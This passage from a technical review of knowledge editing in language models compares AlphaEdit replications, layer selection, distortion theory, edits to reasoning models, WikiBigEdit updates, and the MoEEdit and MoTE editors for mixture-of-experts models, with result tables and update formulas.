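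Suresh and Hariharan did not reproduce the reported quality of the edited models' writing. Their consistency score for the edited Llama3-8B was 3.44, while Fang and colleagues had reported 32.40. This score compares the model's text about a subject with a reference text from Wikipedia. Part of the gap came from a function in the published code that cuts the starting context to the length of the shortest prompt in a batch, which can garble the output for longer prompts. When Suresh and Hariharan replaced that function, the unedited model's scores moved close to the original figures, but the edited model's scores stayed low and its text was still incoherent.

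They could not establish whether the editing or another bug was responsible. If it was the editing, a model with 99% efficacy had lost the ability to write coherent text after 2,000 edits.

### Five newer models

Suresh and Hariharan then applied the same procedure to five models that Fang and colleagues had not tested. These are the CounterFact results, with Llama3-8B for comparison:

| Model | Efficacy before | Efficacy after | Generalization after | Specificity before | Specificity after |
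|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 7.80% | 99.25% | 93.40% | 89.48% | 68.96% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.20% | 97.45% | 90.92% | 87.14% | 66.46% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 15.25% | 91.70% | 87.00% | 85.12% | 59.97% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.65% | 99.80% | 88.78% | 84.01% | 79.97% |
| Phi3-3.8B | 46.35% | 48.85% | 49.95% | 54.46% | 49.70% |
| Gemma2-2B | 12.80% | 45.25% | 48.18% | 86.08% | 55.24% |

AlphaEdit worked on the Llama and Qwen models but failed on Gemma2-2B and Phi3-3.8B. Qwen2.5-3B's specificity fell by only four points, the smallest drop among the models in the study on which AlphaEdit worked, including the original three. On zsRE, efficacy was 88.04% for Llama3.2-1B, 92.88% for Llama3.2-3B and 96.81% for Qwen2.5-3B, but 0.43% for Gemma2-2B and zero for Phi3-3.8B.

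Choosing at random between CounterFact's two answers would give about 50% on all three measures. Phi-3 and the edited Gemma-2 both score close to that.

Phi-3 scored close to chance even before editing, and it gave "Paris" and "Berlin" almost equal probability where only one was right. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that AlphaEdit failed on Phi-3 because the model fuses several weight matrices that Llama models keep separate, which may lead the code to read keys from the wrong place. But fusing matrices changes how they are stored, not the arithmetic, so it should not lower the model's scores before editing. A fault in how the test code ran Phi-3 is the likelier explanation, and in that case the result doesn't show whether AlphaEdit would work on it.

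The Gemma-2 failure is more informative. Suresh and Hariharan first fixed an error in the test, which had put an extra start-of-text token before each answer. The unedited model then behaved normally on CounterFact, giving "Paris" a probability of 0.20 and "Berlin" 0.0001, but editing still broke it. They trace the failure to Gemma-2's normalization step after each feed-forward network. This step rescales the network's output before the model adds it to the token's vector, but AlphaEdit assumes that a change to the output reaches that vector unaltered.

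This explanation is plausible, but it concerns the target values more than the projection. If an update leaves WK₀ unchanged, the normalization step receives the same input and returns the same output, so old keys remain protected. The correction for the new facts is the wrong size because the code calculates how far the token's vector should move and writes that amount into a matrix whose output the model then rescales. Computing the target before the normalization step could probably fix this, but neither Suresh and Hariharan nor Fang and colleagues report testing it.

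All five newer models are smaller than Llama3-8B, so the comparison tests changes in design rather than increases in size. Below 8 billion parameters, the model family matters more than the number of parameters. Across the three Llama models, efficacy rises with size from 91.70% to 97.45% and 99.25%, and the loss of specificity shrinks from 25 points to about 21. But GPT-2 XL, a 2019 design with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 99.50% efficacy, and Qwen2.5-3B did better than Llama3-8B on both efficacy and specificity.

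### From 2,000 edits to 10,000

Fang and colleagues measured general ability on six language tasks up to 3,000 edits and found no loss. Suresh and Hariharan confirmed this and continued to 10,000 edits, testing every 1,000. Llama3-8B's scores on several of the tasks declined steadily after about 5,000 to 7,000 edits. On MMLU, its F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1.

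They checked the CounterFact scores at fewer points:

| Model | Efficacy, 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits | Specificity, 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.50% | 49.22% | 48.48% | 66.05% | 51.31% | 51.84% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.45% | 48.24% | 47.51% | 66.46% | 46.72% | 44.86% |
| Llama3-8B | 99.25% | 49.02% | 69.35% | 68.96% | 49.49% | 52.86% |
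| GPT-J | 99.80% | 48.28% | 97.83% | 75.70% | 51.41% | 62.18% |

All four models score at chance after 5,000 edits, yet GPT-J has almost fully recovered after 10,000. Further edits are unlikely to repair a damaged model. GPT-J also showed no collapse on the six language tasks at 5,000 edits, which is hard to reconcile with an efficacy of 48%. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the test. The scores at 5,000 edits may be wrong, so the decline of Llama3-8B on general tasks is better evidence of a limit than this table is.

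They suggest that the unused directions fill up. Each edit has to leave earlier ones alone, so every new edit has less room than the last. The results at 10,000 edits fit this idea quite well. A key has 6,400 entries in GPT-2 XL and 8,192 in Llama3.2-3B, fewer than the number of edits, and both models stayed at chance. Llama3-8B, with 14,336 entries, did better, and GPT-J, with 16,384, did best. But the idea does not explain why all four models scored so badly at 5,000 edits.

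Suresh and Hariharan also added three benchmarks. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, HellaSwag requires a model to choose the most sensible continuation of a text, and XSTest mixes unsafe requests, which a model should refuse, with harmless ones that sound unsafe. Llama3-8B began with the highest score on all three, and its scores fell the most. Its BoolQ F1 score started above 0.8, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits and ended below 0.1. Its HellaSwag score declined gradually, while its XSTest score was stable to about 5,000 edits and then fell to the level of the weaker models.

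One of the weaker models, Llama3.2-3B, collapsed on BoolQ within the first few thousand edits, so not every model stays stable on every task through 3,000 edits. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL changed little on HellaSwag and XSTest, but they had scored poorly from the start, as Pythia had on MMLU. Llama3-8B's XSTest result matters most for a system in public use, but a single F1 score doesn't show whether the edited model began to answer unsafe requests or to refuse harmless ones.

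### Choosing layers on a new model

To apply a locate-then-edit method to a new model, researchers must choose which layers to edit. ROME's inventors chose theirs with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's name and then restores internal states. If causal tracing found the best layers to edit, researchers could use it to choose the layers in any new model.

The main experiment in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that tracing results barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. The researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and then edited it with ROME at nine layers in turn. For each fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with how much the edit raised the probability of the new answer. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer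 alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME achieved 99% of the largest possible increase in probability at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so much of the effect of layer choice probably comes from the last layer. An edit to layer 6 can change a fact that appears to be stored in layer 18. The researchers suggest that information builds up across many layers and that a strong change in one of them can override the rest.

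The result held for GPT-2 XL, for the zsRE dataset, and for MEMIT and fine-tuning. It also held when the researchers changed the task to erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing explained the most additional variation, only about 3%, in an artificial task that made the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name.

Tracing was still useful for finding the right token, since ROME works better at the last token of the subject's name than at others. For layers, a practical approach on a new model is to make trial edits at several depths and compare the results on paraphrases, neighbouring facts and general tasks. Copying the relative depth from another model is risky because the best layers may differ, and Fang and colleagues edited layers 4 to 8 of 32 in Llama3-8B but 13 to 17 of 48 in GPT-2 XL. Trial edits take more compute on a larger model, but they don't depend on a theory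 of where facts are stored, which is an advantage because the researchers caution that their finding may not hold above 6 billion parameters.

### A theoretical case against weight edits

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* that the damage from editing follows from the geometry of a model's internal vectors. They collect a layer's output vectors for a set of inputs and find the directions along which these vectors vary. Each direction has a singular value, which is larger when the outputs vary more along it. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value is 194 and the smallest is about 0.000003.

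If an edit moves the output by an amount cₖ along direction k, its size relative to the normal variation there is

Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ.

Suppose the outputs normally vary by 10 along one direction and by 0.01 along another. A shift of 0.02 is negligible in the first direction, where the relative distortion R is 0.002, but it is twice the normal variation in the second. The shifts from repeated edits that push the same way add up, so R is about T times as large after T edits as after one. Ren and colleagues found that a single edit often gives an R above 1 in many directions, and that after 1,000 MEMIT edits R is largest in the directions with the smallest singular values.

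The argument depends on three assumptions: the singular values are very uneven, each edit is small, and the directions do not change. Ren and colleagues measured the directions and found that they do change as edits accumulate, which they expect to make the problem worse.

The link between distortion and behaviour is the weakest part of the argument. A large relative change along a direction that later layers do not use would do no harm, and Ren and colleagues accept that a high Rₖ does not by itself imply failure. They support the link with correlations over a series of edits, in which reliability fell as the median Rₖ rose (−0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME). But both distortion and damage grow with the number of edits, so they would correlate even if one did not cause the other. For AlphaEdit, none of the four correlations was statistically significant.

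AlphaEdit deliberately puts its changes in little-used directions, but they are different from the ones in this theory. AlphaEdit looks for directions that are little used by the keys entering the matrix, whereas Ren and colleagues measure variation in a layer's output. AlphaEdit's choice of directions therefore does not by itself make it the worst possible method on this theory.

### Editing a model that reasons before it answers

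Ren and colleagues' experiments are more informative than the theory. The researchers let each edited model write its answer unaided and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge whether the answer's meaning was correct. After a full series of zsRE edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit's reliability was 69.49% and its generalization was 55.50%. When a question required an inference from the new fact, such as reversing the relation, only 8.58% of answers were correct.

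They also edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, so that it works through a problem in text before answering. This matters for transfer because most leading systems now do the same. The table gives the results on zsRE:

| Method | Reliability, one edit | Reliability, series | Generalization, series | Inference, series | Locality, series |
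|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.00% | 3.00% | 3.00% | 4.36% | 15.50% |
| ROME | 36.00% | 1.00% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.00% | 46.00% | 35.00% | 7.62% | 8.00% |
| SCR (retrieval) | 85.00% | 90.00% | 90.00% | 45.26% | 15.50% |

AlphaEdit does not collapse over the series of edits, but more than half of its edits fail even when the model is edited only once. It also damages locality, halving a score that was only 15.50% in the unedited model.

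In the cases that Ren and colleagues examined, an edited model could predict the new fact as the next token but then return to the old fact while reasoning, or invent an explanation to reconcile the two. AlphaEdit can preserve a model's ability to reason even when the model doesn't reason from the new fact. On mathematics problems, it left accuracy almost unchanged after 100 edits, while ROME brought accuracy close to zero.

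SCR, the best-performing method in the table, does not change the model's weights. It stores each update as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. Three of the paper's five authors also developed SCR. Ren and colleagues describe their theory as a hypothesis that further work could refute, not a final case against editing weights.

### Half a million real updates

CounterFact's edits are deliberately false, and most series stop at a few thousand edits. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more realistic test, WikiBigEdit, built from changes to Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. WikiBigEdit has 506,035 question-answer pairs from February to July 2024, in eight batches. Before any update, five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters got an average of 82% of the questions wrong.

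ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates. WISE, which keeps its edits in a separate copy of some weights, avoided collapse, but after 10,000 updates its accuracy was back to the level of the unedited model. Thede and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit.

Two simpler approaches did better. In the first, retrieval, the researchers stored every question with its answer and gave the model the two stored entries most similar to each new question. Accuracy on the stored questions was nearly perfect, as expected when the prompt contains the answer. Accuracy was 78.64% on rephrased questions and 66.16% on questions written in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. Retrieval at most doubled the time taken to answer.

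Retrieval hardly helped when a question needed two facts. For example, a model asked who makes the product that podcasts are named after needs one entry linking podcasts to the iPod and another linking the iPod to Apple, but the question does not mention the iPod. The search found both entries for only 10% of such questions, and even then the models rarely combined them.

The second approach was LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. It beat the editing methods on all the standard measures, though its accuracy declined as batches accumulated. Blending the newly trained weights with the previous ones after each batch largely prevented the decline. After about 100,000 updates, the blended version was the best of the methods that add nothing to the prompt.

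### Would these failures shrink in a larger model?

The limit on the number of edits is the most likely to ease with model size. If AlphaEdit runs out of unused directions, longer keys should provide more of them. But key length grows much more slowly than parameter count. Llama 3.1 405B has about 50 times as many parameters as Llama3-8B, while its keys, at 53,248 entries, are only 3.7 times as long. If the limit grew in proportion to key length, 5,000 edits would become about 18,500, far fewer than the 101,550 updates WikiBigEdit contains for May 2024 alone. A larger model might also use more of its directions and leave fewer free. Wider models can't be assumed to take more edits, since GPT-J collapsed earlier than GPT-2 XL under MEMIT.

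The geometric problem that Ren and colleagues describe has no clear relation to model size. It depends on how unevenly a model's outputs vary, and they report the same pattern across several sizes and families. The largest models they edited had 13 and 14 billion parameters, so their results are evidence against rapid improvement up to that size, but little evidence about models with hundreds of billions.

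Gemma-2's normalization step would interfere with AlphaEdit's update at any model size, but someone who knows about the step can adapt the method. Researchers have already adapted AlphaEdit to mixture-of-experts models and applied it to a model with 70 billion parameters.

There is less reason to expect size to help when a model reasons its way back to the old fact. A larger model usually knows more about a subject, and each related fact that the edit leaves unchanged gives it another way to infer the original answer. Greater capability could also make retrieval more effective, because a model that is better at combining facts would gain more from having both in its prompt.

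## Mixture-of-experts models: editing when knowledge is spread over many experts

In a dense model, a locate-then-edit method changes one feed-forward matrix in each layer it edits. A mixture-of-experts layer has parallel experts, each with its own such matrix, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This lets the model hold far more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token, but an editor has to decide which experts' matrices to change.

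Two research groups published locate-then-edit methods for mixture-of-experts models in 2026. Both methods work on models with 20 to 35 billion parameters, though in one of those models the edit often has no effect when the prompt is reworded.

### The router and the weighted sum

*Mixtral of Experts* (2024) introduced Mixtral-8x7B, whose router picks two of eight experts for each token. Alibaba's newer Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight at a time, so only about 3.3 billion of its 30 billion parameters are active for each token.

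The router stores a vector eₙ for each expert n. It multiplies eₙ by the token's vector u to get a score, keeps the K experts with the highest scores, and converts those scores into weights gₙ that add up to 1. Each chosen expert computes its own key kₙ from u and multiplies it by its own second matrix Wₙ. The layer's output is the weighted sum

v = Σ gₙWₙkₙ.

For example, if K is 2 and the two highest scores are 1.85 and 1, the standard formula (a softmax) gives weights of about 0.7 and 0.3. Each expert is a key-value memory like the one that ROME edits, and the layer returns the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs.

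### One expert or several

Researchers disagree about how widely these models spread a fact. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) cites a claim that using few experts at a time leads to more distributed storage, but it also cites growing evidence that experts specialize by function or meaning.

In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) applied causal tracing to single experts. They added noise to the subject's name, restored either a layer's whole output or one expert's contribution to it, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one returned. For each model, they used half of 256 CounterFact facts to choose a layer and an expert, and the other half to test the choice.

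In the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight experts at a time, a single expert in layer 44 accounted for 51.4% of the recovery that the whole layer produced, and it did better than the other experts active for the same prompts. In Mixtral, which uses two at a time, the chosen expert did worse than the other active one, but the pair that the router had picked did better than other pairs. A fact can therefore depend heavily on one expert in one model and on a pair in another. Lu and colleagues suggest that experts take on narrower roles when a layer has 128 of them, as in Qwen3, than when it has eight, as in Mixtral, but the two models also differ in training data and many other ways.

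These results do not identify which expert to edit. Lu and colleagues restored outputs only at the last token of the prompt. The layer they selected in Qwen3 is near the end of the model, whereas both 2026 editing methods change layers 3 to 7. In dense models, causal tracing barely predicted which layer was best to edit, and nobody has shown that it is better at predicting which expert to edit.

### Cost, coupling and routing shift

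In *MoEEdit*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) identify three obstacles to using dense-model methods on mixture-of-experts models. The plainest is the amount of computation. An editor that treats all the experts in a layer as one large memory has to join their keys end to end. With 128 experts, the joined key is 128 times as long as one expert's, so the matrix to invert has 128², or 16,384, times as many entries, and inverting it takes about 128³, or 2.1 million, times as much computation.

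Wider experts make the problem worse. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists 256 routed experts per layer, each with 2,048-entry keys, for DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. The joint matrix would have 524,288 rows and about 275 billion entries. At four bytes per entry, it would take up 1.1 terabytes, compared with about 17 megabytes for a single expert's matrix.

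Editing only one expert avoids that problem, but the experts are coupled because the layer blends several of their outputs. Suppose a fact needs the layer's output to rise by 1 in some direction, and the router gives two experts weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Editing only the first expert requires shifting its output by 1.43, and editing only the second requires a shift of 3.33. Dividing the edit between them takes smaller shifts of 1.21 and 0.52. But if a reworded prompt is then routed to the second expert and an unedited third one, and the second expert's weight is still 0.3, the output rises by only 0.16.

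The last obstacle, routing shift, arises in later layers. An edit changes one layer's output and therefore the inputs to later routers. If a router selects the eight highest-scoring experts for a token, and the eighth scores 1.00 and the ninth 0.98, an edit that lowers the eighth expert's score by 0.03 will send the token to the ninth instead, even though the edit changed neither the router nor the two experts.

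Work on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model, independently found the same effect. *SEUF* (2024) reports that the choice of experts shifts during unlearning even when the routers' weights stay fixed. A model can then seem to have lost knowledge that remains in experts its routers no longer select. An edited model might likewise retain an old fact and output it again when a different prompt activates the original experts.

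### How MoEEdit computes an update

MoEEdit starts with the same kind of least-squares problem as MEMIT, but with a separate change Δₙ for each expert. If i runs over the new facts and j over prompts whose answers should stay the same, it minimises

Σᵢ‖Σₙ gᵢₙ(Wₙ + Δₙ)kᵢₙ − vᵢ‖² + Σⱼ‖Σₙ gⱼₙΔₙkⱼₙ‖² + λΣₙ‖Δₙ‖².

The first term is the error on the new facts after the experts' outputs are blended, so it accounts for coupling. The second is the disturbance to old outputs, and the third keeps the changes small. If the router did not pick an expert for a fact, that expert's weight is zero and the fact has no effect on it. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each new fact therefore goes into at most eight of the 128 experts in an edited layer.

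MoEEdit then applies AlphaEdit's projection to each expert separately. It computes a projector Pₙ from the keys that the expert receives in 100,000 samples, and allows only changes of the form Δₙ = Δ̂ₙPₙ. This keeps the outputs for the sampled keys almost unchanged, so the second term is unnecessary. It should also limit routing shift, because if a layer's outputs do not change, the next router receives the same input and picks the same experts. This protection does not extend to an edited prompt, where the edit has to change the layer's output.

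The protection may also be uneven across experts. An expert receives keys only from the tokens its router sends it. If 100,000 tokens were each sent to eight of 128 experts and spread evenly, each expert would receive 6,250 tokens. A rarely used expert would receive fewer, so more of its directions would look unused than really are.

To avoid the large joint matrix, the solver updates one expert while holding the others fixed, then moves to the next. If rᵢ is the part of the target that the other experts do not yet supply and k̃ᵢₙ = Pₙkᵢₙ is the projected key, the best change for expert n is

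Δ̂ₙ = (Σᵢ gᵢₙrᵢk̃ᵢₙᵀ)(Σᵢ gᵢₙ²k̃ᵢₙk̃ᵢₙᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

The matrix in the second bracket is only as wide as one expert's key. In the example with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, if λ is 0.1 and each key is the number 1, the first pass gives the two experts changes of 1.19 and 0.27. The second pass revises these to 1.09 and 0.37, and further passes approach the joint optimum of 1.03 and 0.44. Because the problem has a single minimum, the order in which the solver visits the experts affects the result only if the solver stops early.

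Gu and colleagues stopped after four passes on Qwen3-30B-A3B and ten on GPT-OSS-20B. Scores rose quickly at first and then levelled off. In a synthetic test, solving for all the experts at once became infeasible beyond about 60 experts, while solving for them one at a time took an almost constant amount of time up to 128.

### A thousand edits on two models

Gu and colleagues made 1,000 edits in batches of 50 on Qwen3-30B-A3B and on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, which uses four of its 32 experts at a time. They compared MoEEdit with ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with a limit on the size of the change, AdaLoRA (a relative of LoRA) and UnKE, an editor designed for facts in free text. These are the results for two of the four baselines:

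| Model | Method | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact specificity | zsRE efficacy | zsRE generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Unedited | 13.3% | 15.1% | 84.5% | 41.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Fine-tuning | 80.7% | 64.0% | 41.4% | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | UnKE | 89.3% | 82.9% | 48.2% | 31.4% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoEEdit | 99.3% | 94.1% | 81.0% | 84.5% | 78.0% |
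| GPT-OSS-20B | Unedited | 11.8% | 14.7% | 84.5% | 33.2% | 32.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Fine-tuning | 83.4% | 58.4% | 55.7% | 25.6% | 23.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | UnKE | 78.0% | 44.4% | 73.9% | 46.6% | 44.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MoEEdit | 95.9% | 44.1% | 81.1% | 81.7% | 68.4% |

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, MoEEdit does about as well as good editors do on dense models, with specificity falling by only 3.5 points. The small drop may be due more to the Qwen family than to the method, because the dense Qwen2.5-3B lost only four points after twice as many AlphaEdit edits.

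On GPT-OSS-20B, CounterFact efficacy is 95.9%, but generalization is 44.1%, so for more than half of the reworded prompts the old answer is still more probable than the new one. Fine-tuning generalizes better, at 58.4%, but its specificity is 55.7%, little above chance. A model that often gives the edited answer to questions the edit shouldn't affect will also give it to some reworded prompts, so fine-tuning's higher generalization score means little.

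The score may be low because reworded prompts reach experts that the edit did not change. Gu and colleagues did not measure how often a prompt and its paraphrase share experts, so this is a guess. Generalization on zsRE was much better, at 68.4%, which suggests that the wording of the paraphrases matters. Many of CounterFact's paraphrases begin with an irrelevant sentence, which could change the token vectors enough to alter the routing. The added sentence could also weaken the edit without affecting routing, as it would in a dense model.

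The baselines are weak. After fine-tuning on 1,000 zsRE facts, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave the new answers less often than before any editing, so the training had clearly damaged the model. The comparison omits ROME, MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit, although MoEEdit is closely related to AlphaEdit. It shows that MoEEdit does better than four methods that ignore routing, but not how much MoEEdit improves on a simple adaptation of the standard locate-then-edit methods. Gu and colleagues also report no tests of general ability or free-form writing, which revealed serious damage in edited dense models with high efficacy scores.

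### How much the routing shifts

Gu and colleagues measured routing shift using routing similarity, which compares the experts a router picks before and after editing. The score is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. With eight active experts, replacing one gives 7/9, or 78%, and replacing two gives 6/10, or 60%. *GRIP* (2026) uses the same measure for unlearning.

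These are the scores on Qwen3-30B-A3B for prompts that the edits were not meant to affect:

| Method | Layers 11–20 | Layers 21–30 | Layers 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA | 16.4% | 23.8% | 26.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 24.7% | 27.5% | 31.0% |
| UnKE | 49.9% | 41.9% | 43.8% |
| Fine-tuning with a size limit | 48.8% | 50.2% | 53.5% |
| MoEEdit without projection | 73.6% | 73.1% | 73.5% |
| MoEEdit | 87.0% | 88.6% | 90.2% |

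A score of 88% means that an average of about 0.5 experts out of eight have changed, while fine-tuning's scores mean that four or five have. The projection accounts for about 15 points of MoEEdit's score. Even without it, MoEEdit scores at least about 20 points above every baseline. Much of its stability therefore comes from another part of the method, perhaps the small size of least-squares updates.

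Scores on the edited prompts were almost the same, between 86.6% and 89.9%. This is somewhat surprising because the projection is meant to protect only the other prompts. The swaps may come mostly from near-ties between experts, which any small disturbance can reverse. Gu and colleagues likewise think most swaps involve experts with low weights, which contribute little to the output.

### MoTE and the Woodbury identity

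Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates*, showed that the joint problem is less expensive than it looks. For each new fact, they join the experts' keys end to end, each multiplied by its router weight, and make the result one column of a matrix Ψ. If R holds the errors to correct, the best change to all the experts together is

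Δ = RΨᵀ(ΨΨᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

The matrix ΨΨᵀ is enormous, but a batch of 50 facts gives it only 50 independent directions. The Woodbury identity, a standard result in linear algebra, exploits this. Multiplying out both sides shows that

Ψᵀ(ΨΨᵀ + λI) = (ΨᵀΨ + λI)Ψᵀ,

and multiplying by the inverse of each bracket turns the solution into

Δ = R(ΨᵀΨ + λI)⁻¹Ψᵀ.

The matrix to invert now has one row per fact. For a batch of 50 edits to DeepSeek-V3, it would be 50 by 50 instead of 524,288 by 524,288, and the answer would be the same. Inverting the joint matrix, the first of the three obstacles, is therefore mostly no longer a problem when batches are small.

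The shortcut requires the bracket to contain only the new keys and a multiple of the identity matrix. MEMIT's bracket also contains the covariance of the old keys, which for all the experts together would be a full-sized matrix. Like MoEEdit, MoTE instead protects old knowledge with a projection for each expert.

Maksimov and colleagues first combined this solution with a version of MEMIT's method for spreading an edit over several layers. The combined method ran quickly, but its edits often failed on paraphrases. They think this is because the calculation treats the experts as unrelated blocks, even though experts trained together share a lot of structure.

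The full method, MoTE (MoE Tucker Editor), restricts the edit to that shared structure. It stacks the experts' second matrices into a three-dimensional array, indexed by expert, output entry and key entry. It then finds the main patterns along each dimension with a Tucker decomposition, the equivalent for such arrays of finding a matrix's main directions. MoTE keeps these patterns fixed and solves only for a small core array that determines how they combine, so each expert's change is a different mixture of the same few patterns.

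The table compares the methods after 1,000 CounterFact edits. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model from April 2026, has 256 experts per layer, of which eight are active, plus one expert that every token uses. The times exclude the search for the target values, which all three methods do first.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoEEdit | 97.9% | 86.5% | 83.5% | 477.0 s |
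| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Direct port | 94.8% | 69.7% | 83.7% | 81.6 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoTE | 97.0% | 82.6% | 79.6% | 76.8 s |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MoEEdit | 96.9% | 38.8% | 80.9% | 469.2 s |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Direct port | 89.3% | 40.6% | 81.7% | 100.8 s |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MoTE | 94.6% | 37.6% | 81.9% | 88.9 s |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | MoEEdit | 93.4% | 78.6% | 77.8% | 717.4 s |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Direct port | 82.3% | 54.4% | 81.3% | 121.0 s |
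| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | MoTE | 89.2% | 68.4% | 75.3% | 112.5 s |

MoTE is five to six times as fast as MoEEdit and usually a little less accurate. The direct port is almost as fast as MoTE, so nearly all of the speed-up comes from the Woodbury identity and solving at only one layer. The tensor structure improves generalization by 13 to 14 points on the two Qwen models but lowers specificity by four to six points. On GPT-OSS-20B it improves efficacy but not generalization.

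The direct port is not a fair test of MEMIT. MEMIT reruns the model after editing each layer and computes the next layer's update from that layer's new keys, whereas the port solves only for the last layer and writes scaled copies of that update into the earlier ones. Expert 5 in layer 3 has different weights and keys from expert 5 in layer 7, so there is little reason to expect an update computed for one to suit the other. MoTE also solves only once, but it rebuilds the update from each layer's own patterns. This difference could explain MoTE's better generalization just as well as the shared structure does, and the experiments do not separate the two explanations.

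The tensor structure is not enough by itself. MoTE also rescales the weights according to how the keys vary before it searches for patterns, and without this rescaling, efficacy on Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 97.0% to 63.5%. Without the projection, all three CounterFact scores were close to 50% on every model, about the same as choosing between the two answers at random.

### What the repeated MoEEdit tests add

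Maksimov and colleagues also partially checked Gu and colleagues' results for MoEEdit. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, they measured 86.5% generalization on CounterFact, where Gu and colleagues had reported 94.1%. On zsRE, efficacy was 75.3% instead of 84.5%, and on GPT-OSS-20B it was 68.4% instead of 81.7%. The main result holds, but the original scores may be somewhat too high. Maksimov and colleagues seem to have copied the baseline scores for these two models, which match the original ones to the last digit, so the check does not cover the baselines.

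Generalization on GPT-OSS-20B was weak again. Gu and colleagues had edited only layer 5 of that model, compared with five layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, but editing fewer layers probably doesn't explain the weak result, because Maksimov and colleagues edited layers 3 to 5 and got an even lower score, 38.8%. MoTE scores slightly lower than that and the direct port less than two points higher, so the cause is probably the model or how the tests prompt it, rather than any one solver.

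Their routing measurements also cast some doubt on how much routing shift matters. MoTE's routing similarity on Qwen3-30B-A3B is between 60% and 74%, well below MoEEdit's, yet its specificity is only about four points lower. On GPT-OSS-20B, MoTE shifts the routing more than MoEEdit does but has slightly higher specificity. Routing shift clearly happens, but a fair amount of it seems to do little harm on CounterFact's neighbouring prompts. No experiment has held the damage to the experts constant while varying the routing.

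### From 35 billion parameters to 671 billion

The largest mixture-of-experts model that either group edited, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion, with 37 billion active for each token, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025). That is about 19 times the total parameters of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and about ten times the 3.6 billion active parameters of GPT-OSS-20B.

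Searches of research preprints found no locate-then-edit result on a mixture-of-experts model with more than 100 billion parameters. The searches did not cover company websites or blogs, so an unpublished or informal result may exist. The largest dense model in a published test has 123 billion parameters.

The gap in the number of experts is smaller. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 256 routed experts per layer, the same as DeepSeek-V3, and both editors worked on it, though less well than on Qwen3-30B-A3B. With MoEEdit, efficacy was 93.4% on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 97.9% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, while specificity fell from its unedited level by about eight points and one point, respectively. This could mean editing becomes harder with more experts, but Maksimov and colleagues also halved the number of solver passes on the larger model to save time.

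The matrix arithmetic should not prevent a test on a much larger model. For DeepSeek-V3, the projectors for all 256 experts in one layer would take up about 4.3 gigabytes, and the size of the Woodbury inversion depends only on the number of facts in a batch. Holding the model in memory is harder. Both groups used a single graphics processor, but DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes each, and the search for target values requires gradients through most of its layers.

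In models with a shared expert, an editor could write the fact into that expert, which neither group reports trying. Every token passes through the shared expert, so the edited weights would also process reworded prompts, whichever other experts the router chose. The edit could work much as it does in the feed-forward network of a dense model, but the routed experts would still add their own outputs, which might outweigh the change.

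## Models that take images: does an edit hold across text and pictures?

Users of a model that accepts images can ask about a subject without naming it. If an edit works only when the prompt contains the name, anyone who uploads a photograph instead will still get the old fact. Experiments on small open models show that this often happens, though the size of the gap between text and image prompts depends heavily on the editing method and the test.

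### Two routes to one fact

A typical vision-language model consists of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The vision encoder turns a picture into a sequence of vectors. The projector converts these into the kind of vector the language model uses for tokens, and the language model processes them together with the words of the question.

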